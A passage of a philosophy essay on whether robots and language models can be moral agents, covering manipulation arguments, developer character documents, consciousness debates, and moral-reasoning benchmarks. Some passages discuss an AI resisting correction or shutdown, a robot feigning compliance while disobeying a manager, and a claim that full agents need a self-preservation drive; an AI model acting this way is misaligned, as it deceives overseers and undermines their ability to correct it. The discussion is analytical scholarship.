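Gudmunsen adapts the test to machines by proposing that an agent is not autonomous, and cannot be responsible for an action, if that action's causal source is another agent's action. The pothole doesn't meet this condition because it isn't an agent. The proposal also drops any requirement that the other agent intended the result, because Diana would still be manipulating someone if she foresaw the effect without aiming at it.

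Everyone sometimes does things because of other people's influence. Gudmunsen thinks this excuses a person in general only if it is true of a large share of her actions, as it might be for someone indoctrinated by a cult from birth. Ordinary parents do not have this much influence. They decide to have a child, but random and evolutionary processes determine the child's genes, and the child later makes most of her own decisions.

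Gudmunsen argues that a designer's decision is usually more strongly linked to a robot's behaviour than anything in the robot is. He defines design as intentionally making or modifying something physical so that it has a function, and he requires that the function explain much of how the thing behaves, so editing one gene to protect a child from cancer isn't designing the child. Designers also adjust for circumstances to get much the same result. Someone who wanted a golf ball for use on the Moon would make it heavier, and someone who wanted a robot to keep patients company on a noisy ward would give it a camera instead of a microphone. The designer's decision is therefore more strongly linked to the result than the particular parts are. Gudmunsen thinks the designer's decision has this stronger link in every designed system that exists today, including those that learn.

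Gudmunsen does not think all design must rule out moral agency. A designer could leave a robot's desires to chance. Drawing them from a list would not be enough, because somebody has to write the list, and entirely random desires would probably not produce a coherent agent. He prefers artificial organisms that evolve inside a computer. If nobody steers the process towards particular behaviour, evolution could be the source of what the organisms do, as it partly is for us.

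The exception implies that Beth would still be autonomous if she acquired Ann's values by passing through a freak electrical field, with no dean involved. Gudmunsen accepts this, since a field is not an agent. But in both cases Beth loses the values she had worked out for herself, and it is hard to see why she should own the new ones only when they come from the field.

His claim about existing machines also goes further than the test supports. He says that an engineer who sincerely tried to build a free agent would fail, because the engineer's choices would still limit what the agent could do. For example, it might be unable to fly. But the nurse can't fly either, and a limit on what an agent can do doesn't cause what it does within that limit. The test is which cause best predicts a particular action. For a simple robot with one rule, the best predictor may well be the designers' decision.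 For a robot that has learned to handle thousands of different patients, its own processing of this patient's condition may predict what it does tonight better than anything its designers decided years ago.

### Experiments on manipulated agents

These arguments rely on intuitions about Beth, Plum and Manny, so it is useful to know how widely people share those intuitions. In *Manipulating morality* (2015), Phillips and Shaw asked 78 adults about a government that caused a food shortage by destroying farm machinery and food stores. A group of hungry industrial workers then raided a village, stole food and killed innocent people. In one version the government planned all of this to start a war, and in the other it destroyed the food by accident. The workers knew nothing of the government's intentions, so the two situations looked identical to them.

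| | Blame for workers | Blame for government |
|---|---|---|
| Government intended the attack | 4.35 | 6.27 |
| Government caused the shortage by accident | 5.32 | 5.05 |

People blamed the workers less when somebody had planned their crime. A second study, with 334 people, kept the government's plot the same and changed only the village the workers attacked. The workers' average blame was 3.89 when they raided the village the government had in mind and 4.27 when they raided another. The government received about the same blame in both versions, so people weren't moving a fixed amount of blame from one party to the other. A further study traced the effect to a belief that the government was controlling the workers. However, the difference in the second study is small, and the workers' blame didn't fall close to zero in either of the first two studies.

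In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo (2017) ran seven experiments, the first with 480 participants, to find out which feature of manipulation excuses the person manipulated. In one story, a tourist at the top of a Manhattan skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman want to kill, and he deliberately knocks over a table, which kills a man. In a comparison story, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman, who would rather kill someone than be scalded, does the same thing. People judged the businessman less responsible when the tourist had manipulated him.

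The later experiments varied one feature at a time, such as whether the first party foresaw the death or intended it. Responsibility fell most when the manipulator bypassed the other person's mental processes, as the drug does, rather than merely changing his surroundings. This fits Mele's diagnosis of Beth better than it fits the idea that any plan by another agent is an excuse. Murray and Lombrozo also describe a study by Adam Feltz in which people's answers differed significantly across all four of Pereboom's cases, although Pereboom finds no relevant difference between them. People also excused a man less when a brain tumour had affected him than when another agent had.

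Some people excuse manipulated agents, but not everyone does. Taylor and Maranges (2020) report that a substantial number of participants across three experiments withheld responsibility from people who had been manipulated in the past. Their paper, *Are the folk historicists about moral responsibility?*, describes ordinary thinking about responsibility as historical only "to some extent".

Most of these stories concern people who already had minds of their own when somebody interfered. They support excusing Beth much more clearly than excusing Ernie, and a newly built robot resembles Ernie. Feltz's version of Case 2, in which the manipulation is genetic, is closer to the robot's situation, but Plum is human, and people may react differently to a newly built machine.

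### Rules and rewards

The arguments are stronger for some kinds of machine than for others. When a programmer writes "if a patient is distressed, stay", the programmer has decided what the robot will do in that situation, and the robot cannot question or drop the rule. Johnson's account fits this case well, and the programmer is a plausible causal source by Gudmunsen's standard. But we hardly need to appeal to design here, since a robot with only this rule would not be a moral agent even if it had formed by accident.

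With reinforcement learning, the designers choose what to reward and the robot learns how to get it. Hakli and Mäkelä treat the reward function as something the robot wants. That is natural if the robot keeps learning from reward while it works, but many systems don't. Their developers use reward only during training, which leaves them with learned tendencies that may not match what the developers were trying to reward. A robot rewarded when patients stopped crying might have learned to soothe people, or to avoid those who cry for a long time. It didn't choose either tendency and may be unable to get rid of it, so Mele's worry still applies, although it is no longer obvious that anyone planned the tendency.

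Under the causal source test, the more carelessly the designers work, the better the robot's claim to be the source of its own actions, because their decisions predict its behaviour less dependably. This is an odd result, since sloppy design shouldn't make a robot more of a moral agent. Johnson's verdict on the learning worm is more sensible. People who release something whose behaviour they can't foresee are answerable for taking the risk, whatever the machine's own status.

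### Written accounts of a model's character

Language models complicate the question further because they first learn from text by millions of people who were not designing them. The developer then trains the model toward the behavior it wants, and several developers now publish descriptions of the character they are aiming for. If a language model can respond to moral reasons, which is a separate question, these descriptions show how much room its developer intends to leave it to act on them.

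Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, leaves the most room for the model to have values of its own. Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating judgement to laying down strict rules, and it hopes Claude will recognise the values in the document as its own. It also gives a version of Sullins's reply, that everyone's character comes from somewhere. Claude may disagree with Anthropic and refuse to take part in things it finds seriously wrong, as a conscientious objector would, but it may not resist correction or shutdown through deception or sabotage. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to rank this kind of safety above its other ethical values, even if Claude does not accept the company's reasons.

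In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its models' conduct, alongside values such as honesty and care. Instructions are usually the best evidence of what people want, but the model has to use judgement when they don't cover a situation. OpenAI sets firm limits that users cannot remove, and it is looking for ways to train models to understand why the principles matter. Microsoft's draft code puts human control first, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), in THE Journal. A model must allow people to shut it down and must leave a task unfinished if it can complete it only by getting around the rules. Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft.

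Suppose a hospital used each of these models to run a ward robot, and a manager told the robot to leave a terrified patient and count bed linen. Under Anthropic's document, the robot could object openly and perhaps refuse. Under OpenAI's, it would presumably consider whether the manager knew about the patient and really wanted the robot to leave. The only thing Microsoft's draft plainly forbids here is pretending to leave and then staying. All three companies would let staff switch the robot off.

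On Frankfurt's view, a model that truly identified with the values in such a document could own them, even if training produced them. But what the model says about its values is poor evidence that it identifies with them, because training can produce the endorsement along with the values. Beth's sincere approval of her long hours is poor evidence for the same reason. Anthropic concedes the point in its constitution, where it says it does not treat Claude's agreement as strong evidence that the document is right.

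Mele's account is less favourable to one part of Claude's character, the priority it places on accepting correction. Anthropic wants this priority to survive any doubts Claude may have about it. If the training works as intended, Claude will be unable to shed the attitude and will not have arranged this itself, so the attitude will count as compelled. Anthropic has a good reason for this arrangement, since nobody can yet reliably check whether training has given a model good values, and people need to be able to correct the mistakes. That reason justifies Anthropic's decision, but it does not make the attitude Claude's own.

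Mele's test applies to attitudes one at a time, so a model that fails it for one attitude may still pass it for others. A model might be unable to give up its acceptance of shutdown but still be able to revise what it thinks about comforting frightened people. The causal source test supports the same distinction. If a model resisted shutdown, its developer would presumably retrain it until it stopped resisting, so the developer is a strong candidate for the source of its compliance. No developer has comparable control over what the model says to a particular patient.

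These companies also differ from parents in that they can retrain what they made. Parents who dislike how their grown daughter has turned out can argue with her, but a company can change a model's values directly, and the changed model may approve of the result. Anthropic says it asks Claude models for comments on the constitution and may revise it in response. This gives the models a small part in shaping their own values, although Anthropic has already trained the models that comment.

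## What a machine must be capable of to act on moral reasons

Anthropic's models can comment on the values in their constitution, but a comment is a moral judgement only if the model can respond to moral reasons. Likewise, a ward robot that can't respond to moral reasons at all isn't a moral agent, whoever ordered or designed it to stay. Philosophers have proposed several capacities needed to respond to moral reasons, and they disagree most about whether a machine would also need to feel anything.

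### Himma's conditions

Kenneth Himma counts people and dogs as agents because they perform acts, but not trees, because growing leaves is not an act. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) quotes his definition of a moral agent as an agent that can choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand moral rules and apply them correctly in clear cases.

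In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Himma sets a modest requirement for free choice. An agent must at least be the direct cause of its own behaviour, which excludes a man in a helpless rage because somebody has injected him with a drug. Knowing right from wrong demands more. A ward robot would need concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", and would have to understand basic principles, such as that it is wrong to hurt people who have done nothing to deserve it. It would have to recognise the facts that make a principle relevant, such as that the patient is crying, and ignore others, such as her bed number. It would also have to get the obvious cases right. Himma's own example is that anyone who understands the rule against murder can see that it forbids setting fire to a person.

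None of these conditions explicitly requires consciousness, but Himma thinks they all presuppose it. He also argues that accountability makes sense only for conscious beings, because praise and punishment are rational responses only to those who can feel pride or shame. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because people praise and blame the dead, and a nurse deserves a patient's gratitude even if she never hears of it. Himma could reply that the dead could feel while they were alive, and that the nurse can feel now. But then the purpose of praise isn't to produce a feeling, and he needs another reason why the capacity to feel matters.

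### Moral zombies

Philosophers of mind use the word "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one, but has no experiences. It shouts when it touches a hot stove but feels no pain. In *Moral zombies*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz (2021) imagines such creatures giving to charity, betraying their friends and protecting the weak without ever feeling guilt or sympathy. She argues that they could do good and harm, as hurricanes can do harm, but couldn't be moral agents. She thinks algorithms are partial zombies, since they perform some human tasks with no experience of doing so.

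Véliz gives the example of a robot that sees somebody struggling with heavy groceries and offers to carry them. A human helper might offer because the other person's arms ache. Véliz argues that for the robot this fact is an instruction rather than a reason, because the robot has no desire to relieve anyone and no idea what aching arms feel like. She makes a similar point about a zombie standing on a woman's foot. The zombie steps off when the woman tells it that this hurts, but if it has never felt pain, it is unclear whether her pain was its reason for moving.

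Véliz's argument is partly about motivation. Like David Hume, she thinks that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act morally, and that feelings must provide the motivation. A machine's "values" are entries on a list, each with a number for how much it counts, and "entities that do not feel cannot value". The argument is also about understanding. A person who considers doing something that would injure someone remembers what pain is like, and flinches. This person needs to know what some pain is like, but not necessarily from the same injury, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

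Véliz offers psychopaths as evidence that intelligence is not enough for moral agency. They can be very clever and report accurately what other people consider wrong, yet they show no guilt or shame, and some philosophers deny that they are full moral agents. But psychopaths do have experiences, so they can't show whether something without experiences could be a moral agent. If Véliz is right, Moor was wrong to treat explicit and full ethical agents as separate kinds, because only something conscious could identify ethical problems and respond to them properly.

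Véliz argued in 2021 that people cannot persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons and can only program it differently. That argument is weaker now, because a nurse can tell a language model that the patient would rather be alone, and the model may well change its advice without anyone changing its program. Véliz could answer that the nurse has merely supplied a new input. She would then have to explain how a reason differs from an input, and her explanation would have to depend on feeling.

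*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) sets out and criticises the philosopher Raffaele Rodogno's argument that nobody can use the concept "morally wrong" correctly without mastering when certain emotions are appropriate. Rodogno compares a machine without emotions to a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequency of everything she touches. She could draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people draw, but she couldn't grasp why some colours calm people, because that depends on how the colours look.

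### Semler's reply

Jen Semler imagines a team of philosophers and computer scientists who can give a robot any capacity except phenomenal consciousness, and argues that they could still build a moral agent. She allows that the robot would need access consciousness, meaning that its memory and reasoning can use the same information. She considers four capacities that moral agency requires, and argues that an agent could have each of them without feeling anything.

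The first capability is intentional action. On the standard theory, an action is intentional if the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Many of these states don't feel like anything. Semler's Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, and holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea wants a marker to write on a whiteboard, but she needn't feel a craving for it. She wants to write on the whiteboard to share what she knows, and that desire may not feel like anything either.

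A critic can object that Thea does have feelings, even if this desire isn't one of them. She would be annoyed if the marker ran dry and pleased if her students understood. In a machine with no feelings at all, a "desire" would just be a state that steers behaviour towards some result, which even a thermostat has. Semler's view fits a theory many philosophers hold, which defines desires by what they do in combination with beliefs. But Véliz rejects that theory when she says that nothing can matter to a robot.

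The second capacity is having moral concepts, which toddlers lack although they can act. Semler argues that a person can have the concept of sandpaper without ever having touched any, and that having the concept of pain similarly doesn't require feeling pain. We think about other people's pain without feeling it. A machine could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave and that causing it is bad. Semler argues against Rodogno that it would be odd to deny that a blind woman has the concept of red merely because she can't make a few inferences about it. The woman could learn that blue calms people and find out from neuroscience why it does. She might also guess that red suggests anger, because fire and blood are red.

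Semler divides the third capacity, responsiveness to moral reasons, into three parts. An agent must notice the morally relevant facts, treat them as counting for or against an act, and be able to change course because of them. In her example, Aleks can take a quick route home and injure a bystander, or take a slower one and injure nobody. He might notice the bystander without treating the injury as a reason to take the slower route. Véliz thinks an agent can change course for a reason only if it feels moved by it. Semler replies that people often decide without much emotion, and that feelings mislead them as well as guide them. She mentions Arkin's suggestion that armed robots might behave better than soldiers because they don't get frightened or frustrated.

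Semler's example of a machine acting for a moral reason is one that believes helping a stranger is right and desires to do what is right. Here she relies on the account of desire she gave for action, so a critic who doubts that an unfeeling machine can want anything will doubt this step too.

The last capacity is moral understanding. Hills breaks it down into six abilities, such as explaining a judgement in one's own words, and none of them obviously involves feeling. Semler adds that people understand many wrongs they have never experienced. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that another person is one. Nobody can imagine what it is like to be an octopus in pain, yet people understand why it is wrong to hurt octopuses.

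These examples show that moral understanding doesn't require any particular experience, but not that someone could have it without any experience at all. A person who has never tasted a mango can get a fair idea of it from peaches, but someone who has never tasted anything has nothing to compare it to. Semler concedes that her claim is speculative, since nothing that exists today has moral understanding without consciousness. She rests her case on the burden of proof, asking why knowing that pain is bad wouldn't be enough for someone who has never felt any.

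A critic could answer that an unfeeling machine has to take the badness of pain on trust. A child who burns her hand discovers for herself that pain is bad, whereas the machine learns it only from what people say and how they behave, and to that extent its morality depends on deferring to them. This is a disadvantage, but it needn't disqualify the machine. People also rely on others to tell them how bad most misfortunes are, and they can reason well from what they hear.

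Semler also imagines a zombie that injures someone, explains why this was wrong and offers compensation. She sees no reason to excuse it just because it doesn't know how the injury feels, though she accepts that philosophers who base responsibility on emotions will disagree. If she is right, moral agents need not be moral patients. A robot could deserve blame for abandoning a frightened patient, even if nobody could wrong the robot by breaking it up for parts.

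### Keshet on sampling and choice

Semler doesn't claim that any existing machine is a moral agent, and she rules out cash machines and simple chatbots. Language models are harder to dismiss because they can discuss moral reasons at length. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one. The procedure can always pick the most likely token, or it can draw at random according to the probabilities, in which case the same question may get different answers.

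Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that systems of this kind cannot be morally responsible. The argument covers models built on the transformer, the design behind most language models, and runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. To bear commitments, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to attribute its actions to itself.
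3. Agency of this kind is free will in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems lack both intrinsic intentionality and self-attributed action.
5. Transformer-based systems are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

A man who deliberately deceives someone has committed himself to a course of action and can be asked to defend or disown it. Nobody blames a man who hits someone during an epileptic seizure, because he has not committed himself to anything. This contrast supports the first premise, and few philosophers would dispute it.

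Intentionality, in the second premise, is the property of being about something. Keshet calls it intrinsic when a state has meaning for whoever is in it, and derived when the meaning comes from other people's interpretation. Someone who thinks "there is a dog in the yard" is mistaken if the yard is empty. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room is broken rather than mistaken, because only the people who read it take the number to be about the temperature. Making a promise is an example of self-attributed action, because the person understands that she has bound herself to do something and can later recognise that she has kept or broken her promise.

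Keshet treats free will as acting for reasons and owning what one does, so the third premise doesn't require the universe to be unpredictable. The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Keshet says a model learns statistical patterns among tokens, and cites John Searle and Stevan Harnad, who argued long before language models that a system can't understand symbols by relating them only to other symbols. Some models also process images and sound, but Keshet thinks text still dominates their answers. Models also don't stand by what they produce. A model may assert that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking them, with no capacity to reconcile the two.

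Keshet argues that even if a model could have given a different answer, that doesn't mean it chose the one it gave, because randomness makes an answer unpredictable without making anyone its author. He says much the same about models that write out their reasoning first, or that generate several solutions and keep the most common. They select by likelihood or by a score, and in his view they never weigh reasons as reasons.

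Keshet is right that drawing a token isn't choosing, but this settles less than the paper's title suggests. Suppose a ward robot run by a language model stays with a frightened patient on nine nights out of ten. Sampling may help explain why it leaves on the tenth. But moral agency depends on why the robot was much more likely to stay than leave, and that depends on the calculation before the draw. If that calculation takes proper account of the patient's fear, a little randomness at the end doesn't undermine the robot's agency, just as a nurse is still an agent if she tosses a coin to decide which side of the bed to sit on.

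Keshet also describes only the prediction stage of training. Developers usually then reward the better of a model's own answers, so those answers help shape the model.

### Weak reasons-responsiveness

In *Against Coercion*, Maria Sekatskaya (2026) takes a very different view of the same machines. As a functionalist, she identifies mental states by their causal roles, whether they occur in a brain or a computer. She thinks people who say a model merely predicts text confuse the goal of its training with the mechanism that achieves that goal. The most efficient way to predict what people write may be to build an internal model of the world they are writing about.

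Sekatskaya supports this with research by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who found what looks like an internal workspace in Anthropic's Claude models. Problems with several steps pass through this workspace, while the models handle routine grammar and word associations elsewhere. The workspace's contents affect the answer before the model produces its first token. She takes this to show that something functionally like deliberation determines what models write. If so, the deliberation happens before the sampling, and Keshet's point about randomness doesn't apply to it.

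Sekatskaya takes her standard for responding to reasons from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. An agent is weakly reasons-responsive if there is at least one possible situation in which it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently, and would act on it. She says this is enough for both human and artificial agents, because neither has to be perfectly rational, and that current models arguably show some of this responsiveness. Developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict. She compares balancing them to reviewing a friend's mediocre novel, where no fixed rule can determine how much honesty is too much. A model can manage such conflicts only by tracking what people want and why, and she asks why a system that responds to other people's reasons couldn't respond to its own.

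Weak reasons-responsiveness is a very low standard, however. A robot that abandoned frightened patients in every situation except a fire would meet it. Fischer and Ravizza concluded that responsibility also requires the reasons a person recognises to form an intelligible pattern and to include some moral reasons. A machine can also track what people want without caring whether they get it. A model that softens its criticism of a novel may be responding to the novelist's feelings as a moral reason, or it may have learned which answers people reward.

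Sekatskaya holds that a complete agent must not only be responsive to reasons but also have a drive to preserve itself, the ability to start acting without a prompt, psychological continuity over time, and a stable personality that governs how it changes. She calls today's reasoning models "emergent agents" rather than complete ones, and expects later models to have what these lack.

Keshet and Sekatskaya reach different conclusions, but both think that an agent can be free in a deterministic world, and both cite Fischer and Ravizza. They disagree about Keshet's fourth premise. For Sekatskaya, an internal state that plays the full role of a belief is a belief, and nothing more is needed to make it meaningful for the system. Keshet thinks a state could play that role and still mean nothing to the system.

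Keshet replies to functionalists that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't establish meaning. That is true, but functionalists also care about how a system's internal states cause one another, so the reply misses much of their view. The workspace research is relevant evidence for them. But carrying the concept of fear in a workspace falls short of being committed to a frightened patient.

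The two are closer on commitment. Suppose a robot run by a language model promises a patient that it will be back at four. To be committed, it would have to remember the promise, give it weight when another task came up at five to four, and treat a failure to return as its own failure. Sekatskaya thinks that a model carries beliefs and intentions forward within one conversation, but that a full agent needs a memory that outlasts it. Without one, the robot might keep its promise but have no record of it the next day. Engineers can give a robot a longer memory, but Keshet would presumably say that this would only make it better at imitating commitment. That objection has little to do with transformers or sampling, and would apply to any machine whose states had no meaning for it.

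### The moral Turing test

Philosophers may not settle that dispute soon, but experiments can help answer the narrower question of whether a model's moral judgements depend on moral reasons. An early proposal was to test whether a machine could pass for a moral person. In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges text with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. In 2000, Colin Allen and colleagues proposed a moral version, and a comparative version in which the judge decides whose answers are morally better.

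Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried both. They collected two sets of explanations of why ten acts, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, were or weren't wrong. GPT-4 wrote one set, and the researchers picked the other from the best answers by students in an introductory philosophy course. 286 American adults compared the answers without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They rated GPT-4's as better in almost every respect, including how virtuous and trustworthy the author seemed. When the researchers revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair, participants identified GPT-4's answer more often than chance, possibly because it was better written.

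GPT-4 thus seemed moral to participants, though it did not pass for human. Neither result shows why it gave its answers. Participants judged ten short passages about fairly clear wrongs, and a model trained on thousands of similar explanations could write good ones without being able to handle a new case. Until recently, fluent and fitting speech was reasonable evidence of thought, and Descartes believed that no machine could produce it across the whole range of human situations. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that language models have made such speech unreliable as evidence of thought. They compare the impression of a mind behind the words to seeing a face in a cloud, but add that the impression may not always be an illusion.

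### Varying the facts

The philosopher Joshua May distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. He made the distinction in an interview with UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham. May was part of a group from Google DeepMind and several universities that published a roadmap for better tests in *Nature* in 2026.

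To test for competence, a researcher changes one fact at a time. If the fact matters morally, the verdict should change when there is enough reason to change it. If the fact doesn't matter, the verdict should stay the same. For a robot that is sitting with a frightened patient, the test might look like this:

| What the researcher changes | Does it matter morally? | What a competent robot does |
|---|---|---|
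| The patient calms down and falls asleep | Yes | Leaves |
| The patient asks to be alone | Yes | Leaves, and perhaps looks in later |
| Someone in the next room stops breathing | Yes | Goes for help |
| The patient is in bed nine, not bed six | No | Stays |
| It is Tuesday, not Monday | No | Stays |
| The nurse asks "Should you leave?", not "Should you stay?" | No | Stays |

A robot that stays in all six cases is following a fixed rule, while one that changes its mind in all six is merely suggestible. The researcher should also check that the robot's stated reasons match its choices across the cases. If it says it stayed because the patient was afraid, taking away the fear ought to affect whether it stays. She should watch what the robot does as well as what it says, because a model could give the right verdict every time and still make the robot leave the patient.

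According to UAB Reporter, the roadmap identifies three problems in designing such tests. The first is that models have already absorbed most published moral puzzles and the commentary on them, so a model may give a correct answer from memory. Testers therefore need cases that no model has seen, and the *Nature* paper includes a contrived one about family relationships complicated by artificial insemination. Gudmunsen's Moral Decision Machine would pass the test in every row of the table by copying if its database contained a good enough match.

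The second problem is that which features are relevant depends on the context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party. Testers must vary many such features, separately and together, while allowing for what the researchers call brittleness. In one case, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to reply briefly in their own words or choose from a list.

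The third difficulty is that moral norms vary between cultures and between areas of life, so there may be no single set of right answers to test against. The researchers don't think better test questions can solve this, and they suggest that an international effort may have to develop tests for different cultures. May doubts that current systems have moral competence but thinks future ones might.

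Most existing tests were not designed to check whether a machine can act on moral reasons. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that researchers mainly checked whether models matched human verdicts. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, add that testers rely too much on prepackaged scenarios with the moral features already highlighted. Such scenarios don't test whether a model can notice those features itself, as hospital staff must when a patient is frightened.

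### What the tests have found

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on 22 realistic dilemmas. Some set self-interest against the common good, and others set the best overall result against a moral rule. A representative sample of 285 Americans answered them, as did models including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The models sometimes gave advice and sometimes answered as if they were participants. They were more altruistic than the people in the dilemmas about self-interest. In the others, they showed a stronger omission bias than the people did, usually favouring doing nothing over acting.

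A second study, with 490 participants, found the same omission bias and also a bias toward answering "no". All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however Cheung and colleagues phrased the question, so a change of wording could reverse the advice although the physical action stayed the same. A model with this bias might answer "no" both when a nurse asks whether to stay with a patient and when she asks whether to leave. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases persisted in more naturalistic dilemmas, where human participants showed neither.

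The two biases don't count equally against the models. Many philosophers think that harming someone is worse than failing to prevent a similar harm, so a preference for inaction could reflect a moral view, even if the models take it too far. The other bias is a clear failure to give the same verdict when nothing relevant has changed, because no moral view makes the right act depend on whether the question is worded for a yes or a no.

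Other researchers have found similar failures. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, showed that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences were unsound because the way the options were presented had distorted the results. In a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues, irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in cases with little ambiguity.

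The most optimistic recent evidence comes from *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026), which re-examines a benchmark called MoReBench. For each of the benchmark's 1,000 moral dilemmas, human experts wrote a checklist of points that a good analysis should include. Strong models' answers covered only about 60 to 75 per cent of these points, which seemed to show that the models reason poorly. Zhu and Lazar objected that the two groups had done different tasks, since the experts had listed considerations and the models had written analyses. So they asked models to write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas, and had another model judge how much of the experts' checklists these covered.

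| Model | Human points covered by the model's checklist (%) | Score of the model's open-ended answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |

Even the two small Llama models identified most of the points that the philosophers thought relevant. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in the models' checklists and 2,542 that appeared only in the human ones, although they had picked dilemmas likely to favour the humans. But many of the models' extra points concerned how to present an analysis, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or suggesting practical steps. For consequences, duties and roles combined, the counts were nearly equal, at 1,448 for the models and 1,330 for the humans.

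Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the human-written checklist items broke the benchmark's own rule against being too specific. After they had GPT-5.4 rewrite these items and Gemini 3.1 Pro check the results, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent. This is good evidence that the original checklists made models look worse than they were, but weaker evidence that the models reason well, since models rewrote the items and another model graded the answers. The revised benchmark may also be too easy to separate good reasoning from adequate reasoning, since a small model, Gemma 3 4B, scored 89.0 per cent on it, within a point of GPT-5.4.

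These findings are compatible with those of Cheung and colleagues because the studies measured different things. Zhu and Lazar show that models can list the reasons that bear on a case and organise them into an analysis. They didn't vary the facts to see whether those reasons controlled the verdict, and they say that their results don't settle whether models judge for the right sort of reasons. The bias studies suggest that reasons often don't fully control the verdict, at least in the models tested, several of which are now a few generations old. This still counts as reasons-responsiveness by Sekatskaya's weak standard, but it is patchy competence by the roadmap's standard.

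Inconsistency alone doesn't disqualify a moral agent, or there would be very few. Human judgements also shift with the wording of a question, and a nurse who is short with her last patient because she is tired is still responsible for it. But when a colleague points this out, she can usually see that tiredness was no reason to be unkind and try to do better on the next shift. Researchers could test a model for the same ability by showing it that its verdict had changed with the wording, then checking whether the correction carried over to cases it had not seen.

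Almost all of this evidence comes from what models wrote about text that people had prepared for them. Zhu and Lazar cite one exception, a 2025 study that used first-person video to test models' grasp of physical and social norms. The best models did far worse than people. A hospital that wants to know whether its robot responds to moral reasons should therefore run the six cases on a real ward, with actors as patients, and record where the robot goes.

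## Robots programmed to behave compassionately

Suppose the hospital runs those six cases, and the robot stays, leaves and goes for help exactly when it should. Visitors might well call it compassionate, and its makers might say they had programmed it to be. Whether they would be right depends on what compassion involves, because a machine can have some of the qualities that usually go together in a kind person without having the others.

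### The parts of compassion

On a common definition, compassion has four parts: noticing that someone is suffering, being moved by it, wanting to relieve it, and acting on that wish. A nurse can have some of these without the rest. She may see that a patient is afraid and feel nothing, or feel so upset for him that she has to leave the room.

Empathy overlaps with compassion, and psychologists also divide it into components. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) distinguishes three. Cognitive empathy is recognising what another person feels. Emotional empathy, which many psychologists call affective empathy, is sharing the feeling. Motivational empathy is wanting to protect or improve the other person's wellbeing. Cognitive empathy helps a nurse notice that a patient is afraid, and emotional empathy is one way she can be moved by his fear,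 though she can also pity him without feeling afraid herself.

The psychologist Mark Davis thinks the word "empathy" now covers so much that researchers should name the parts instead. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, he asks what people mean when they say AI provides empathy. They might mean that its messages show understanding or that it offers compassion, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

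Engineers can test whether a robot notices suffering by playing it recordings of crying, laughing and coughing and seeing whether it tells them apart. Staff can also watch how it responds. It is harder to establish whether the robot wants to relieve the suffering. A robot that tries a second way of calming a patient when the first fails, and stops once he is calm, behaves as if his comfort were its goal, but its goal might only be silence. The hospital could check by giving the robot a way to achieve silence without comfort, such as closing the door so that its microphone no longer picks up the crying. A robot that closes the door and leaves did not want to relieve the patient's suffering, even in the thin sense in which a chess program wants to win.

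Nobody has a comparable test for whether a robot is emotionally moved. Being moved seems to require experiences, and researchers disagree about how to tell whether a machine has any.

### Psychopathy and autism

If morality requires only cognitive empathy, a machine that reads people well may have what it needs. Philosophers have looked for evidence in two groups who seem to have one kind of empathy without the other. Psychologists often describe people with psychopathic traits as able to work out what others feel without caring. They have described many autistic people as finding it hard to infer what others think and feel, but caring once they know. In 2010 Alice Jones and colleagues found this contrast between boys with psychopathic tendencies and autistic boys.

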